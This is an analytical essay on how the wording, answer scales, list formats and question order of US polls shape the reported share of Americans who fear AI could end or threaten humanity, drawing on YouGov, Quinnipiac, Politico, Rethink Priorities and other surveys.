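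Quinnipiac's threat wording covers milder disasters, and it also leaves open whether the threat comes from AI itself or from people using it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can say that AI systems threaten human survival. The same person might hesitate to tell YouGov that AI "will cause" the end of humanity, because they feel the terrorists would be the cause.

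In the same poll, 53% thought that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, so at least 20% of adults must have been concerned about human survival without expecting AI to be harmful on balance in their own daily lives. Those answers make sense if people consider the danger serious but remote, and the phrase "could potentially" encourages such answers.

### Broader and milder outcomes

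If the severity of the outcome decided how people answer, any change that made a question easier to affirm would raise the figure. YouGov made such a change by asking about "a technology" ending the human race. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are technologies too, so everyone who is concerned that AI will end humanity has reason to be concerned that some technology will, and a few people who don't fear AI would likely share that broader concern.

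But the broader question produced a lower figure. YouGov found 41% concerned about "a technology" (14% very and 26% somewhat, which add to 41% before rounding), compared with 45% about AI a month later. The 4-point difference is within the margin of error, which is almost 5 points for this pair. Even so, unless opinion or the influence of the earlier questions changed between the polls, adding every other dangerous technology to the question raised concern by about one point at most.

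The likely reason is that people react to the thing named without thinking through what it includes. "Technology" brings to mind objects that most people like. In the same YouGov survey, 72% said that computers had affected their own lives positively, while 30% said so of AI. Psychologists have found similar mistakes in other settings, where people judge a specific, vivid event to be more likely than a general category that contains it. So respondents only loosely follow the logic of the previous pages, that a weaker claim should always attract at least as many people as a stronger one.

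Different pollsters have also gotten the same number by asking about very different threats. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a September poll of 2,000 adults from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance to develop nuclear or biological weapons or to blackmail users. This was one of the mildest outcomes any of the polls asked about, since a single blackmailed user would justify a yes. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. A year later, Politico asked about the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 63% rated it at least moderate. Common Dreams reported that result under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), so a reader could easily take the same percentage as evidence of two very different opinions.

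Older polls on the AI Impacts list are also inconsistent. In 2017, 50% of respondents in a Morning Consult poll agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. A year later, the Brookings Institution found that only 32% considered AI a threat to humans at all. The stronger claim got more support, presumably because of how the pollsters presented it.

The best evidence that the outcome does matter comes from the AIPI poll, which asked the same voters about several outcomes. 86% said it was at least somewhat likely that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, while 76% were concerned about a threat to human existence. The gap is also 10 points if only the two strongest answers to each question are counted (53% and 43%). However, the answer options changed from "likely" to "concerned" between the two questions, so the severity of the outcome may not explain the whole gap.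 In the same survey, 55% agreed with the statement "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence." AIPI could have published that figure as the share of voters who fear AI, and it would have been a more literal description than the 76%.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried in September 2026 that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This combines the firm verb "will" with a mild outcome, since an AI agent that drained a few bank accounts would count. The finding is therefore equally consistent with Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's lower figures, and it doesn't show that most Americans fear AI will destroy humanity.

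### "Without proper safeguards"

A pollster can also attach a condition to a question. In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter on pausing AI development. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

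Agreeing with this says little about what a person expects to happen. The overall chance of harm depends on three numbers:

P(harm) = P(harm without safeguards) × P(no safeguards) + P(harm with safeguards) × P(safeguards)

Someone might think harm is 90% likely without safeguards and 5% likely with them, and give a 20% chance that companies will neglect safeguards. Their overall estimate of the chance of harm would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 22%. This person belongs in the "very likely" half of the sample but thinks AI will probably do no significant harm.

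Half of the respondents in this survey expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, so the condition did not seem remote to them. For them, the conditional and unconditional answers would be nearly the same. But the published totals don't show how many people gave both answers, and "significant harm" is much less severe than extinction.

Respondents had also read that expert-level AI could pursue complex goals independently. They had then read a description of superhuman AI, which mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" and said that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. After reading this, 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

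Extinction stood out little from the other risks. Respondents judged five others as well, including the concentration of power and the transformation of human society, and between 61% and 66% called each of them a good reason not to go ahead. Almost anyone who thought extinction was a real prospect would surely rank it above the transformation of society. Either many people dismissed extinction as improbable, or they were expressing a general view of superhuman AI and gave much the same answer whatever risk the survey named. The second possibility would explain why changing the outcome named in a question so often has little effect on the answers.

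### Do advocacy groups get higher numbers?

Several of these polls come from organisations that want the public to worry about AI. AI Impacts names AIPI, Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities among those that may have agendas. AIPI has an interest in finding concern, since the release announcing its first poll said its core mission was to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI".

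A sponsor can act on such an interest without being dishonest, by choosing which dangers to ask about, how to phrase them, which answers to offer and which results to release. AIPI's question, for example, offered three affirmative answers out of four, which favours a high affirmative total.

Advocates did not invent the threat wording, though. Monmouth used it eight years before AIPI existed. Quinnipiac got 73% with a softer verb than AIPI's, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) from July reports that the university fully funds its polls. In the same week as AIPI's survey, a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll asked registered voters whether AI can be dangerous or the fears are overblown, and 74% chose dangerous. Rethink Priorities, by contrast, published some of the lowest figures. A sponsor's cause is therefore a poor guide to whether its figure will be high or low.

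The strongest evidence against AIPI is the 15-point difference on the extinction-priority sentence, where its choice of words could not have raised the result. Surveying voters rather than all adults probably explains only a little of that difference. In the Demand Progress poll, which reported results for both groups, 66% of registered voters said yes, compared with 63% of all adults. The twenty-odd other questions about AI in AIPI's poll may explain more, and AIPI chose those questions.

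Some of the inflation that critics might blame on sponsors comes from how others report the polls. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* repeated AIPI's version, in which 76% "thought" AI could eventually pose a threat. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* changed "could" to "will", describing voters as worried that machines will pose a threat to humanity. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) overstated Monmouth's poll within a day, though that poll had no sponsor with a cause. It summarised the poll's 55% as people who "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat", although Monmouth had asked only how worried they were.

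### Nobody seems to have run the experiment

A pollster could settle most of this by randomly assigning respondents to threat or extinction wording. No one appears to have published such a test for the American public, so every estimate above comes from comparing separate polls. Among people with an opinion, the best estimates of the effect of threat wording range from 2 to 8 points in 2023 and from 4 to 16 points in September 2026.

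An ordinary poll would be too small to narrow this down. With n people answering each version and a design effect d, the margin of error on the gap between two versions is at most

margin = 1.96 × √( 0.5 × d / n )

For a sample of 1,100 split in half, with YouGov's typical design effect of 1.7, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is almost 8 points, so a poll could easily miss a true effect of 5 points. A margin of 4 points requires about 4,100 respondents. A pollster could measure the effects of both the verb ("could" or "will") and the outcome ("threaten" or "end") at once by giving each quarter of such a sample a different combination, because each comparison would still use every respondent. YouGov's poll of April 3, 2023 was five times that size. If YouGov had varied the outcome between two halves of that sample, it would have measured the difference to within 2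 points.

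## Do questions about concern, likelihood and probability measure the same thing?

People often worry about things they don't expect to happen. A homeowner may think a fire is very unlikely and still worry enough to buy insurance. A poll on how concerned Americans are that AI will end humanity could therefore give a very different result from a poll on how likely they think that is, even if both describe the same outcome.

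Pollsters have asked about extinction from AI with concern scales, likelihood scales, percentages, lists of possible causes, and open questions that suggest no cause. The results below come from two short periods, so changes in opinion can explain little of the differences between them.

| Date | Answer counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
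| Apr 2023 | AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, no time limit | 44% | YouGov |
| Apr 2023 | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| Apr 2023 | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Apr 2023 | AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |
| June 2025 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% | YouGov |
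| Aug 2025 | AI is among the (up to three) most likely causes of extinction | 16% | YouGov |
| Oct 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |

All three results from 2025 come from YouGov's panel, so opt-in recruitment can't explain why they range from 16% to 53%. The wording of the outcome varied slightly, from "human extinction" to "destroy humanity", but even the larger change from asking about extinction to asking only about a threat seems to move results by much less than 37 points. Most of the difference must come from whether people were asked to report their concern, judge likelihood or estimate a probability.

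### What "concerned" can mean

In their report on Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, Jamie Elsey and David Moss point out that people can understand YouGov's concern question in several ways. A respondent might judge how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Two people could both put the chance at one in a thousand, yet one might answer "not very concerned" because it almost certainly won't happen, and the other "very concerned" because everyone would die. YouGov would count one as concerned and the other as unconcerned, even though they agree about the risk.

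This ambiguity probably raises the figure a little, since few people want to sound indifferent to the death of everyone on Earth. But most respondents seem to have taken probability into account. If they had considered only how bad extinction would be, every cause would have scored about the same. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, concern about nine causes ranged from 66% for nuclear weapons to 25% for an alien invasion. YouGov skipped the concern question for anyone who called a cause impossible, which must have lowered the figure for aliens. Even so, a worldwide inability to have children, which is easier to imagine, scored only 31%.

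Concern differs from likelihood, though. In the same poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. At least 20% of respondents therefore thought it at least somewhat likely but weren't concerned. They may expect it only in the distant future or not regard it as a misfortune.

For AI, the two totals were almost equal, at 46% concerned and 44% likely, but they don't show how many people gave both answers. The two groups surely overlap, though in theory they might not, since they add up to only 90% of the sample.

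Rethink Priorities tried to measure worry separately by asking people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. It found that 28% worried at least a fair amount, including fewer than 10% who worried a lot, while 72% worried only a little or not at all. The question covers job losses, fraud and everything else people dislike about AI, yet 28% is lower than the 46% who told YouGov that month that they were concerned about extinction. If the two samples are comparable, at least 18% of Americans were "concerned" about AI ending the human race but worried little about AI from day to day. Rethink Priorities didn't ask how much people worry about other subjects, so we can't tell whether 28% is high or low for a daily worry.

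Elsey and Moss also found that daily worry was most strongly linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good overall, and less strongly to expecting extinction within fifty years. Even sincere worry about AI is therefore a poor predictor of what someone thinks about extinction.

### One poll, four headlines

The total from the Politico poll depends heavily on which answers someone adds up. The Express Tribune reported that 17% of the 2,064 adults called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, which leaves about 15% who gave no answer.

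| Answers counted | Share of all adults | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 20% |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% | 44% |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | 74% |
| Any risk at all | 78% | 92% |

Common Dreams put 63% in its headline, while Sputnik led with 78%. A sceptical editor could have used 63% for the opposite story, because 63% of respondents also did not call the risk significant or almost certain. That group combines the 26% who chose "moderate", the 22% who saw little or no risk, and the 15% who didn't answer.

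The answer options also mix two kinds of judgement. "Almost certain" describes a probability, but "significant" and "moderate" describe the size of a risk, and in everyday speech a risk is larger when the possible harm is worse. Many patients would call a 2% chance of dying in an operation a significant risk, and someone could reasonably say the same of a 2% chance that AI destroys humanity. Politico's scale is therefore ambiguous in some of the same ways as a concern scale. Even "almost certain" is weaker than it looks, because according to the Express Tribune the question was whether AI "could" destroy humanity, not whether it will.

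Another answer in the same poll suggests that "moderate" was often a fairly mild judgement. Public First found that 48% favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks, so at least 15% of adults saw at least a moderate risk to humanity but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have feared that other countries would overtake the United States, since 37% of respondents were willing to accept the risks to keep America in the lead.

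The answer options also affect how partisan the fear appears. Landymore reports that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose "almost certain", but were 10 points apart on whether the risk was at least moderate. On YouGov's concern scale that month, liberals and conservatives were 17 points apart. Some of the wider gap probably comes from comparing ideology rather than votes, because many Harris voters are moderates. The gap may also be wider because answers about concern reflect people's feelings about AI companies and the government as well as their estimate of the danger.

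### The same beliefs can produce many percentages

When a poll describes likelihood in words, each respondent decides what "likely" means. Pollsters can avoid this by asking for a percentage. Rethink Priorities did so in a US survey, which it describes in a later report on British opinion. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Half of the respondents therefore gave a probability of about 15% or more, which is alarmingly high for human extinction, yet many people would call a 15% chance unlikely.

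Suppose that a word such as "likely" means a probability of at least t, and write F(t) for the share of people whose own estimate is below t. Then

share who choose the word = 1 − F(t)

A milder word has a lower t, so more people choose it, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

Imagine ten people who put the chance of extinction at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Their median is 15% and their most common answer is 1%, as in the Rethink Priorities survey. If "likely" means more than 50%, two of the ten think extinction is likely. If "somewhat likely" means 20% or more, five think it is at least somewhat likely. If they consider a 10% chance a moderate risk, six see at least a moderate risk.

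These shares are not far from The Argument's 27%, Yahoo's 53% and Politico's 63%, which shows that all three polls could accurately describe the same public. The ten estimates are invented, so the resemblance isn't evidence that Americans think this way.

Percentage answers can also be hard to interpret. Some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea, and 1% may just mean "practically never". Hardly anyone has practice estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

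In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults how likely extinction from AI was within ten and fifty years, and gave them words rather than percentages to choose from. The most common answer was "not at all likely". The published figures, 9% for ten years and 22% for fifty, count only people who answered "moderately likely" or higher, which excludes those who chose "slightly likely". Some of those people might have chosen "somewhat likely" on YouGov's scale and been counted in its 44%.

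YouGov also set no time limit when it asked about extinction from AI, and a time limit can change the answers considerably. When its poll asked about the end of the human race from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within the next decade and 51% within the next thousand years. The gap between 22% and 44% is therefore not evidence that either organisation measured opinion badly.

Respondents might also understate or exaggerate their fears to avoid seeming hysterical or naive. To check, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. This assumes that people will describe others' views honestly even when they are embarrassed about their own. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, compared with the 9% who gave that answer themselves. The gap could mean that people understated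 their own fears or that they overestimated everyone else's. It doesn't suggest that people exaggerated their fears.

The number of answer options can matter too. In January 2023, 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, but Rethink Priorities found 48% in April with a similar question. Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm, so people with a slight preference didn't have to choose the middle answer. Only 19% of its respondents expected equal amounts of both, compared with 46% of Monmouth's. However, Rethink Priorities also found a smaller share expecting more harm, at 31% compared with 41%, although drawing people out of the middle should have raised it. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made it sound more threatening.

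### Yahoo's 53% and The Argument's 27%

Yahoo/YouGov and The Argument both asked how likely AI is to bring about the end of humanity, but Yahoo's figure is almost twice as high. The 26-point gap is about seven times the margin of error for the difference between the two polls, even after allowing for weighting. A real change in opinion is unlikely to explain the gap, because concern on YouGov's question was 43% four months before Yahoo's poll and 45% two months before The Argument's.

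Yahoo's respondents rated how likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity", and according to Android Central, the 53% combines the "somewhat likely" and "very likely" answers. The Argument sells its full results to subscribers, and Jain's free summary doesn't include the exact question or the answer options.

Those options could explain much of the gap. If The Argument offered a middle answer such as "neither likely nor unlikely", people who put the chance at 30% or 40% could have chosen it, whereas they might choose "somewhat likely" on a scale without a middle. If The Argument's question set a time limit, that would also have lowered its figure.

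The polls also asked about slightly different outcomes. "Extinct" means nobody is left alive, while a respondent could take "destroy humanity" to mean the collapse of civilisation, or even the loss of what makes people humane. The difference in the populations surveyed probably doesn't explain why The Argument's figure is lower. In the Demand Progress poll, registered voters were slightly more worried than adults in general, so the gap might have been a little wider if The Argument had surveyed all adults.

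Yahoo/YouGov also asked at least nineteen questions about AI before the statement about destroying humanity, although some were only for people who had used chatbots. That statement was one of a set of five, so it is possible to check whether people were simply saying "likely" to everything.

### Did people call everything likely?

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with or affirm whatever statement a survey presents. It can raise the apparent level of fear whenever the fearful answer is also the affirmative one. Yahoo's five statements, as Android Central lists them, give some reason to suspect it:

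| Statement, in short | Somewhat or very likely |
|---|---|
| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become advanced enough to help with problems like curing cancer | 60% |
| AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

Majorities called each statement likely, including some that seem to conflict. The shares for "never surpass human intelligence" and "humans can't control it" add to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both likely.

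A simple model shows how much acquiescence this could imply. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents call everything likely, and that nobody else affirms both of these statements. The two results can then add up to at most

2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a

The agreement rates add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have agreed regardless of what the statement said. Removing that 24% leaves 76%, of whom (53 − 24) / 76, or 38%, think AI will probably destroy humanity. Acquiescence would then have added about 15 points to Yahoo's headline figure of 53%.

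The true effect is probably smaller, because the two statements don't really exclude each other. People can lose control of things less intelligent than themselves, such as viruses and wildfires. A respondent could also call a 40% chance "somewhat likely", and two opposite outcomes can each be at least that likely.

YouGov's poll on nine causes of extinction suggests a smaller upper limit for *a*. Someone who affirmed everything would have said they were concerned about all nine, but only 10% of respondents did. If *a* is 10%, Yahoo's figure becomes (53 − 10) / 90, or 48%, so acquiescence added only about 5 points. This limit isn't strict either, since even people who usually say yes may find an alien invasion too silly to call a concern. Still, acquiescence seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between Yahoo and The Argument.

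Pollsters can reduce the problem by offering two opposing views instead of a single statement. In 2025, Gallup asked people whether AI was just the next technological advance or a novel threat, and most demographic groups were closely split. In May 2023, 54% chose danger over benefit in Quinnipiac's poll, fewer than the 61% who agreed with the Reuters/Ipsos statement. But a balanced choice can still produce a high figure, such as the 74% who chose "dangerous" in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll.

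A direct test would ask half of a sample how likely it is that AI will destroy humanity and the other half how likely it is that AI never will. If 53% called the first outcome likely and 60% called the second likely, the 53% would not mean that a majority expected AI to destroy humanity.

### Choosing from a list, or without one

When people choose from a list of possible causes of extinction, they compare dangers rather than judge AI alone. Someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of ending humanity will leave it out if three other causes seem more likely. Another person may consider human extinction almost impossible and still choose AI as the least implausible cause. The share who choose AI can therefore be lower or higher than the share who seriously expect it to cause extinction.

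On YouGov's August 2025 list of eleven named causes, AI came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). Respondents could choose up to three causes. This limit kept some people from choosing AI, but many left choices unused. The shares for all causes, including "other", add up to 208%, compared with 270% if the 90% who gave an answer had all chosen three. Each of them could leave at most two choices unused, so the 62-point gap means that at least 31% of respondents had an unused choice. Since only 16% chose AI, at least 15% could have added it and did not.

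Allowing only one choice lowers the figure further. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, and only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. The 4% excludes anyone who thought AI was the second most likely cause, however close.

A list also reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, asked Americans to write down the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100, without suggesting any. According to Rethink Priorities, about 7% mentioned AI, less than half the share who chose it from YouGov's list.

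British results show a similar difference. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three things that could cause extinction in the next hundred years, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. About 17% had chosen it from a YouGov list in 2023. Climate change did better unprompted, with 58% naming it and 38% choosing it from the list. This may be partly because almost everyone filled in all three blanks, while people using the list chose about two causes on average. Giving more answers should have raised the unprompted figure for AI too, so its lower figure is more notable.

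Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of extinction from AI on their own but find it plausible once somebody mentions it. In that case, many of the people who tell YouGov they are concerned weren't thinking about it before they were asked. Or people may think of it but worry that the answer will look silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list would reassure them. In that case, open questions understate the concern people already have.

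The American figure of 7% dates from 2024 or earlier, and more people might name AI now. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open questions between March 23 and April 3, 2026, recorded their spoken answers, and found widespread concern. But the questions were about AI, so the survey couldn't show how many people would have thought of AI unprompted.

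### Leaving out the undecided

Some scales also produce more undecided respondents than others. If y is the share of people who give a worried answer and n the share who give a calm one, then the worried share among those with an opinion is

y / (y + n)

This calculation makes three of the best-known polls look almost identical. The Reuters/Ipsos figures are from May 2023, as the technology news site Slashdot quoted them in *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*, and the Quinnipiac figures are from the university's September 2026 poll.

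| Poll | Worried | Calm | No opinion | Worried, among those with an opinion | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 63% | 22% | 15% | 74% | 63–78% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 61% | 22% | 17% | 73% | 61–78% |
| Quinnipiac | 73% | 25% | 2% | 74% | 73–75% |

The published figures differ by up to 12 points, but the adjusted ones differ by no more than about a point. One could conclude that three quarters of Americans with an opinion fear AI catastrophe, and that pollsters differ mainly in how many people they let avoid the question.

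The agreement is probably at least partly a coincidence. Reuters/Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, Politico asked how large a risk was, and Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about a threat. The Quinnipiac poll also came more than three years after the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Politico's figure is 74% only if "moderate" counts as a worried answer. It falls to 44% without those answers and rises to 92% if every degree of risk is included.

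Other polls don't fit the pattern either. In April 2026, 45% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race and 38% were not, which gives 54% concerned when undecided respondents are excluded. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race earlier that year, 41% were concerned and 45% were not, which gives 48%. If undecided respondents were the main reason polls disagree, these adjusted figures should also be about 74%.

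The last column of the table drops the assumption that the undecided would split like everyone else. Its lower figure counts all of them as not worried, and its higher figure counts them all as worried. If they split evenly instead, the worried share is about 70% in the Politico and Reuters/Ipsos polls and 74% in the Quinnipiac poll.

Undecided people may be less worried about AI than others. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, frequent users of AI tools were much less likely than Americans overall to be unsure about a pause in AI development. Frequent users were also more concerned about extinction than people who never used AI. If the same pattern holds for questions about catastrophe, the undecided include many people who don't use AI and don't worry much about it, and leaving out the undecided makes the public look more fearful than it is.

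Undecided respondents can't explain the gap between Yahoo and The Argument. Excluding them would raise The Argument's 27% to Yahoo's 53% only if about half of The Argument's voters had given no opinion, and excluding them from Yahoo's poll would raise its figure too.

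## Do the questions asked earlier in a survey change the answer?

When a poll finds that many people fear AI will end humanity, critics often suspect that earlier questions made respondents more fearful. In April 2023, this criticism from journalists and on social media led YouGov to run a second poll within days. YouGov asked different questions before the one on extinction, but the result didn't change.

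### How one question affects the next

In 1948, researchers asked some Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send news home, and 37% said yes. Among respondents who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes to admitting Communist reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) attribute differences like this to a norm of fairness in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. People who have just claimed a right for their own side find it awkward to refuse it to the other.

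An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. In 1979 the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Support was 61% among people randomly assigned to get this question first and 48% among those who first answered a question about a serious birth defect. Not wanting another child may seem a weak reason compared with a birth defect.

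The same result might instead come from how respondents interpret the question. After answering one about birth defects, they may assume that the next concerns only healthy pregnancies. Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in twelve countries between 2013 and 2015 and found a problem with both explanations, which require people to consider a birth defect the better reason for an abortion. In Norway and Denmark, respondents accepted the two reasons equally, but the order still moved the answer by about 10 points. In *Conditional Order Effects*, Smith (1982) called question order probably the "least developed and most problematic aspect of survey research", and its effects are still hard to predict.

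In a poll on AI, these mechanisms can work against each other, so alarming questions may not raise concern overall. A question that quotes a warning about AI brings dangers to mind and should raise concern about extinction. A question about nuclear war might lower it, because AI seems mild by comparison. If a pollster asks when AI will overtake human intelligence, respondents may gather that serious people expect it to.

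Question order also usually matters less than the famous experiments suggest. The 36-point effect of 1948 depended on a pair of questions that made one of the answers look hypocritical, and it was considerably smaller when Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. In Stark and colleagues' two American samples, the abortion effect was 10 points and 5.5 points, and the second was only marginally distinguishable from chance. Schuman and Presser also looked for order effects that nobody had planned. In a 1971 Detroit survey, 113 attitude questions came after experiments that varied the earlier questions. Eight of them showed a statistically significant difference, and about six would have done so by chance.

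### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

The first poll had only three questions. YouGov asked 20,810 adults how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, and then whether they supported a six-month pause in some AI development. The pause question mentioned an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders and quoted their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". The extinction question came next, worded as in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and 46% were concerned.

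For the second poll, on April 7–11, YouGov interviewed 1,000 adult citizens and made several changes at once. Most of them could have moved the result either way:

| Change in the second poll | Why it might lower concern | Why it might raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| No question on AI overtaking human intelligence, and the pause question came later | People had not just read a warning about AI | No obvious reason |
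| Questions on human extinction in general came first | Thinking about spans of up to a million years may make extinction seem remote | Extinction was already on people's minds |
| People rated how likely AI was to end humanity before giving their concern | Those who answered "impossible" skipped the concern question | Those who answered "likely" may have felt bound to be concerned |
| Eight other possible causes appeared alongside AI | AI may seem mild next to nuclear war | People may have repeated the same worried answer down the list |

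Again 46% were concerned, with 18% "very" and 28% "somewhat", compared with 19% and 27% in the first poll. The option to answer "impossible" probably made little difference, because few of the one in ten who chose it for AI would have called themselves concerned in the first poll.

The match is less exact than it looks, because the second poll was small. The margin of error on the difference between the two results is

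margin = 1.96 × √( 0.46 × 0.54 / 20,810 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000 ) = 3.2 points

before weighting, and about 4 points after it. Nearly all of this comes from the second poll, so the enormous size of the first one hardly helps. The changes could together have raised or lowered concern by 3 or 4 points without anyone being able to tell.

They could also have had large effects that cancelled out. If removing the warning lowered concern by 8 points and the list of causes raised it by 8, YouGov would have found 46% both times, and the critics and YouGov would each have been partly right.

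But that would take some luck. Suppose two changes have independent effects, each following a bell curve centred on zero. If the typical size of each effect (its standard deviation) is 10 points, their total falls within 4 points of zero about 22% of the time. If it is 2 points, this happens about 84% of the time. A match like YouGov's is therefore nearly four times as likely if context matters little. This is decent evidence for a small effect, but anyone who started out confident in a large one could reasonably still believe in it.

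Another reason for caution is that support for a pause fell 8 points between the two polls, even though the question was worded identically. Whatever caused that drop may also have lowered concern about extinction. If so, the new context must have raised that concern again.

The fall in support for a pause counts against the common suspicion that questions about extinction strongly prime people to want protection from AI. In the second poll, people reached the pause question after considering nine ways for humanity to end, one of which was AI, so strong priming should have raised support.

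Younger adults were also more concerned than older ones in both polls, even with the new questions. Stark and colleagues found a similar consistency across countries. Changing the question order affected the level of support for abortion, but countries with higher support in one order also tended to have higher support in the other (a correlation of 0.91). Question order can therefore distort a national total while leaving comparisons between groups mostly intact.

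### Did the "profound risks" matter?

YouGov directly tested one possible reason the polls disagree by randomly assigning respondents in the second poll to one of three versions of the pause question. The plain version also appeared in YouGov's June 2023 poll, and Rethink Priorities asked a version with arguments from both sides in April.

| Poll | Text in the pause question | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
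|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Apr 3 | Letter | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, Apr 7–11 | None | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, Apr 7–11 | Letter | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, Apr 7–11 | Letter and critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, Apr | Letter and critics | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| YouGov, June | None | 56% | 20% | 74% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least in the versions it tested. The results fit that conclusion, but the test was weak. The margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 7.5 points, or 9 to 10 after weighting, so the letter's true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 13 points.

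Still, the best estimate is that the letter and its quotation, the most alarming text in the first poll, changed the answer to the question about a pause by only about 4 points. If that is right, they probably didn't change the answer to the next question, about extinction, by much more. A warning from technology leaders is also a direct argument for a pause, but it affects concern about extinction only if people keep it in mind.

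Rethink Priorities' poll found the lowest support, and the organisation suggests its more neutral wording may be the reason. The question attributed the letter to "some" leaders rather than more than 1,000, and gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. The 20% of respondents who took a neutral position explain little of the 9-point gap with YouGov's balanced version, because leaving out everyone who didn't take a side only narrows it to 8 points. The two organisations also recruited people differently, but it's impossible to tell from these results how much that contributed.

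In June, YouGov asked the plain pause question immediately after showing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Despite this strong prompt, it found 56% support, one point below its April figure for the same wording. The April respondents had also just answered questions about extinction, so the similar results suggest that a formal statement from experts adds little to the effect of a list of catastrophes. They don't show how people would answer without any prompt.

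### Nuclear weapons worried more people than extinction did

Near the start of the second April poll, before naming any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. At least 23% of respondents therefore said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, even though they had not said they were concerned about humanity ending when asked earlier.

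The inconsistency is even larger across all nine causes. Only 17% of respondents were unconcerned about all of them, so 83% were concerned about at least one. At least 40% must have been concerned about a particular way for humanity to end without having expressed concern about humanity ending at all.

YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Nuclear weapons can't end humanity unless humanity ends, so

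P(nuclear weapons end humanity) ≤ P(humanity ends)

Anyone who reverses these probabilities has made a mistake. But YouGov asked about concern, which doesn't have to follow the rules of probability.

Whether the answers are irrational depends on what concern is. Suppose it means expected harm. If cause *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of ending humanity and that ending would be *bᵢ* bad, then

concern about extinction = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + p₃b₃ + …

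Concern about nuclear weapons is one term in this sum, so the total can't be smaller than that concern unless another term is negative. The term for an act of God might be negative, since some believers may look forward to one.

People may also picture something different when they hear the general question. Human extinction with no stated cause could be a gentle decline a million years from now, while nuclear weapons suggest burning cities within their own lifetimes. Someone who answers according to how horrible the picture is can be more concerned about nuclear weapons without contradiction. Or they might be thinking of a nuclear war that most people would survive, which would still be dreadful.

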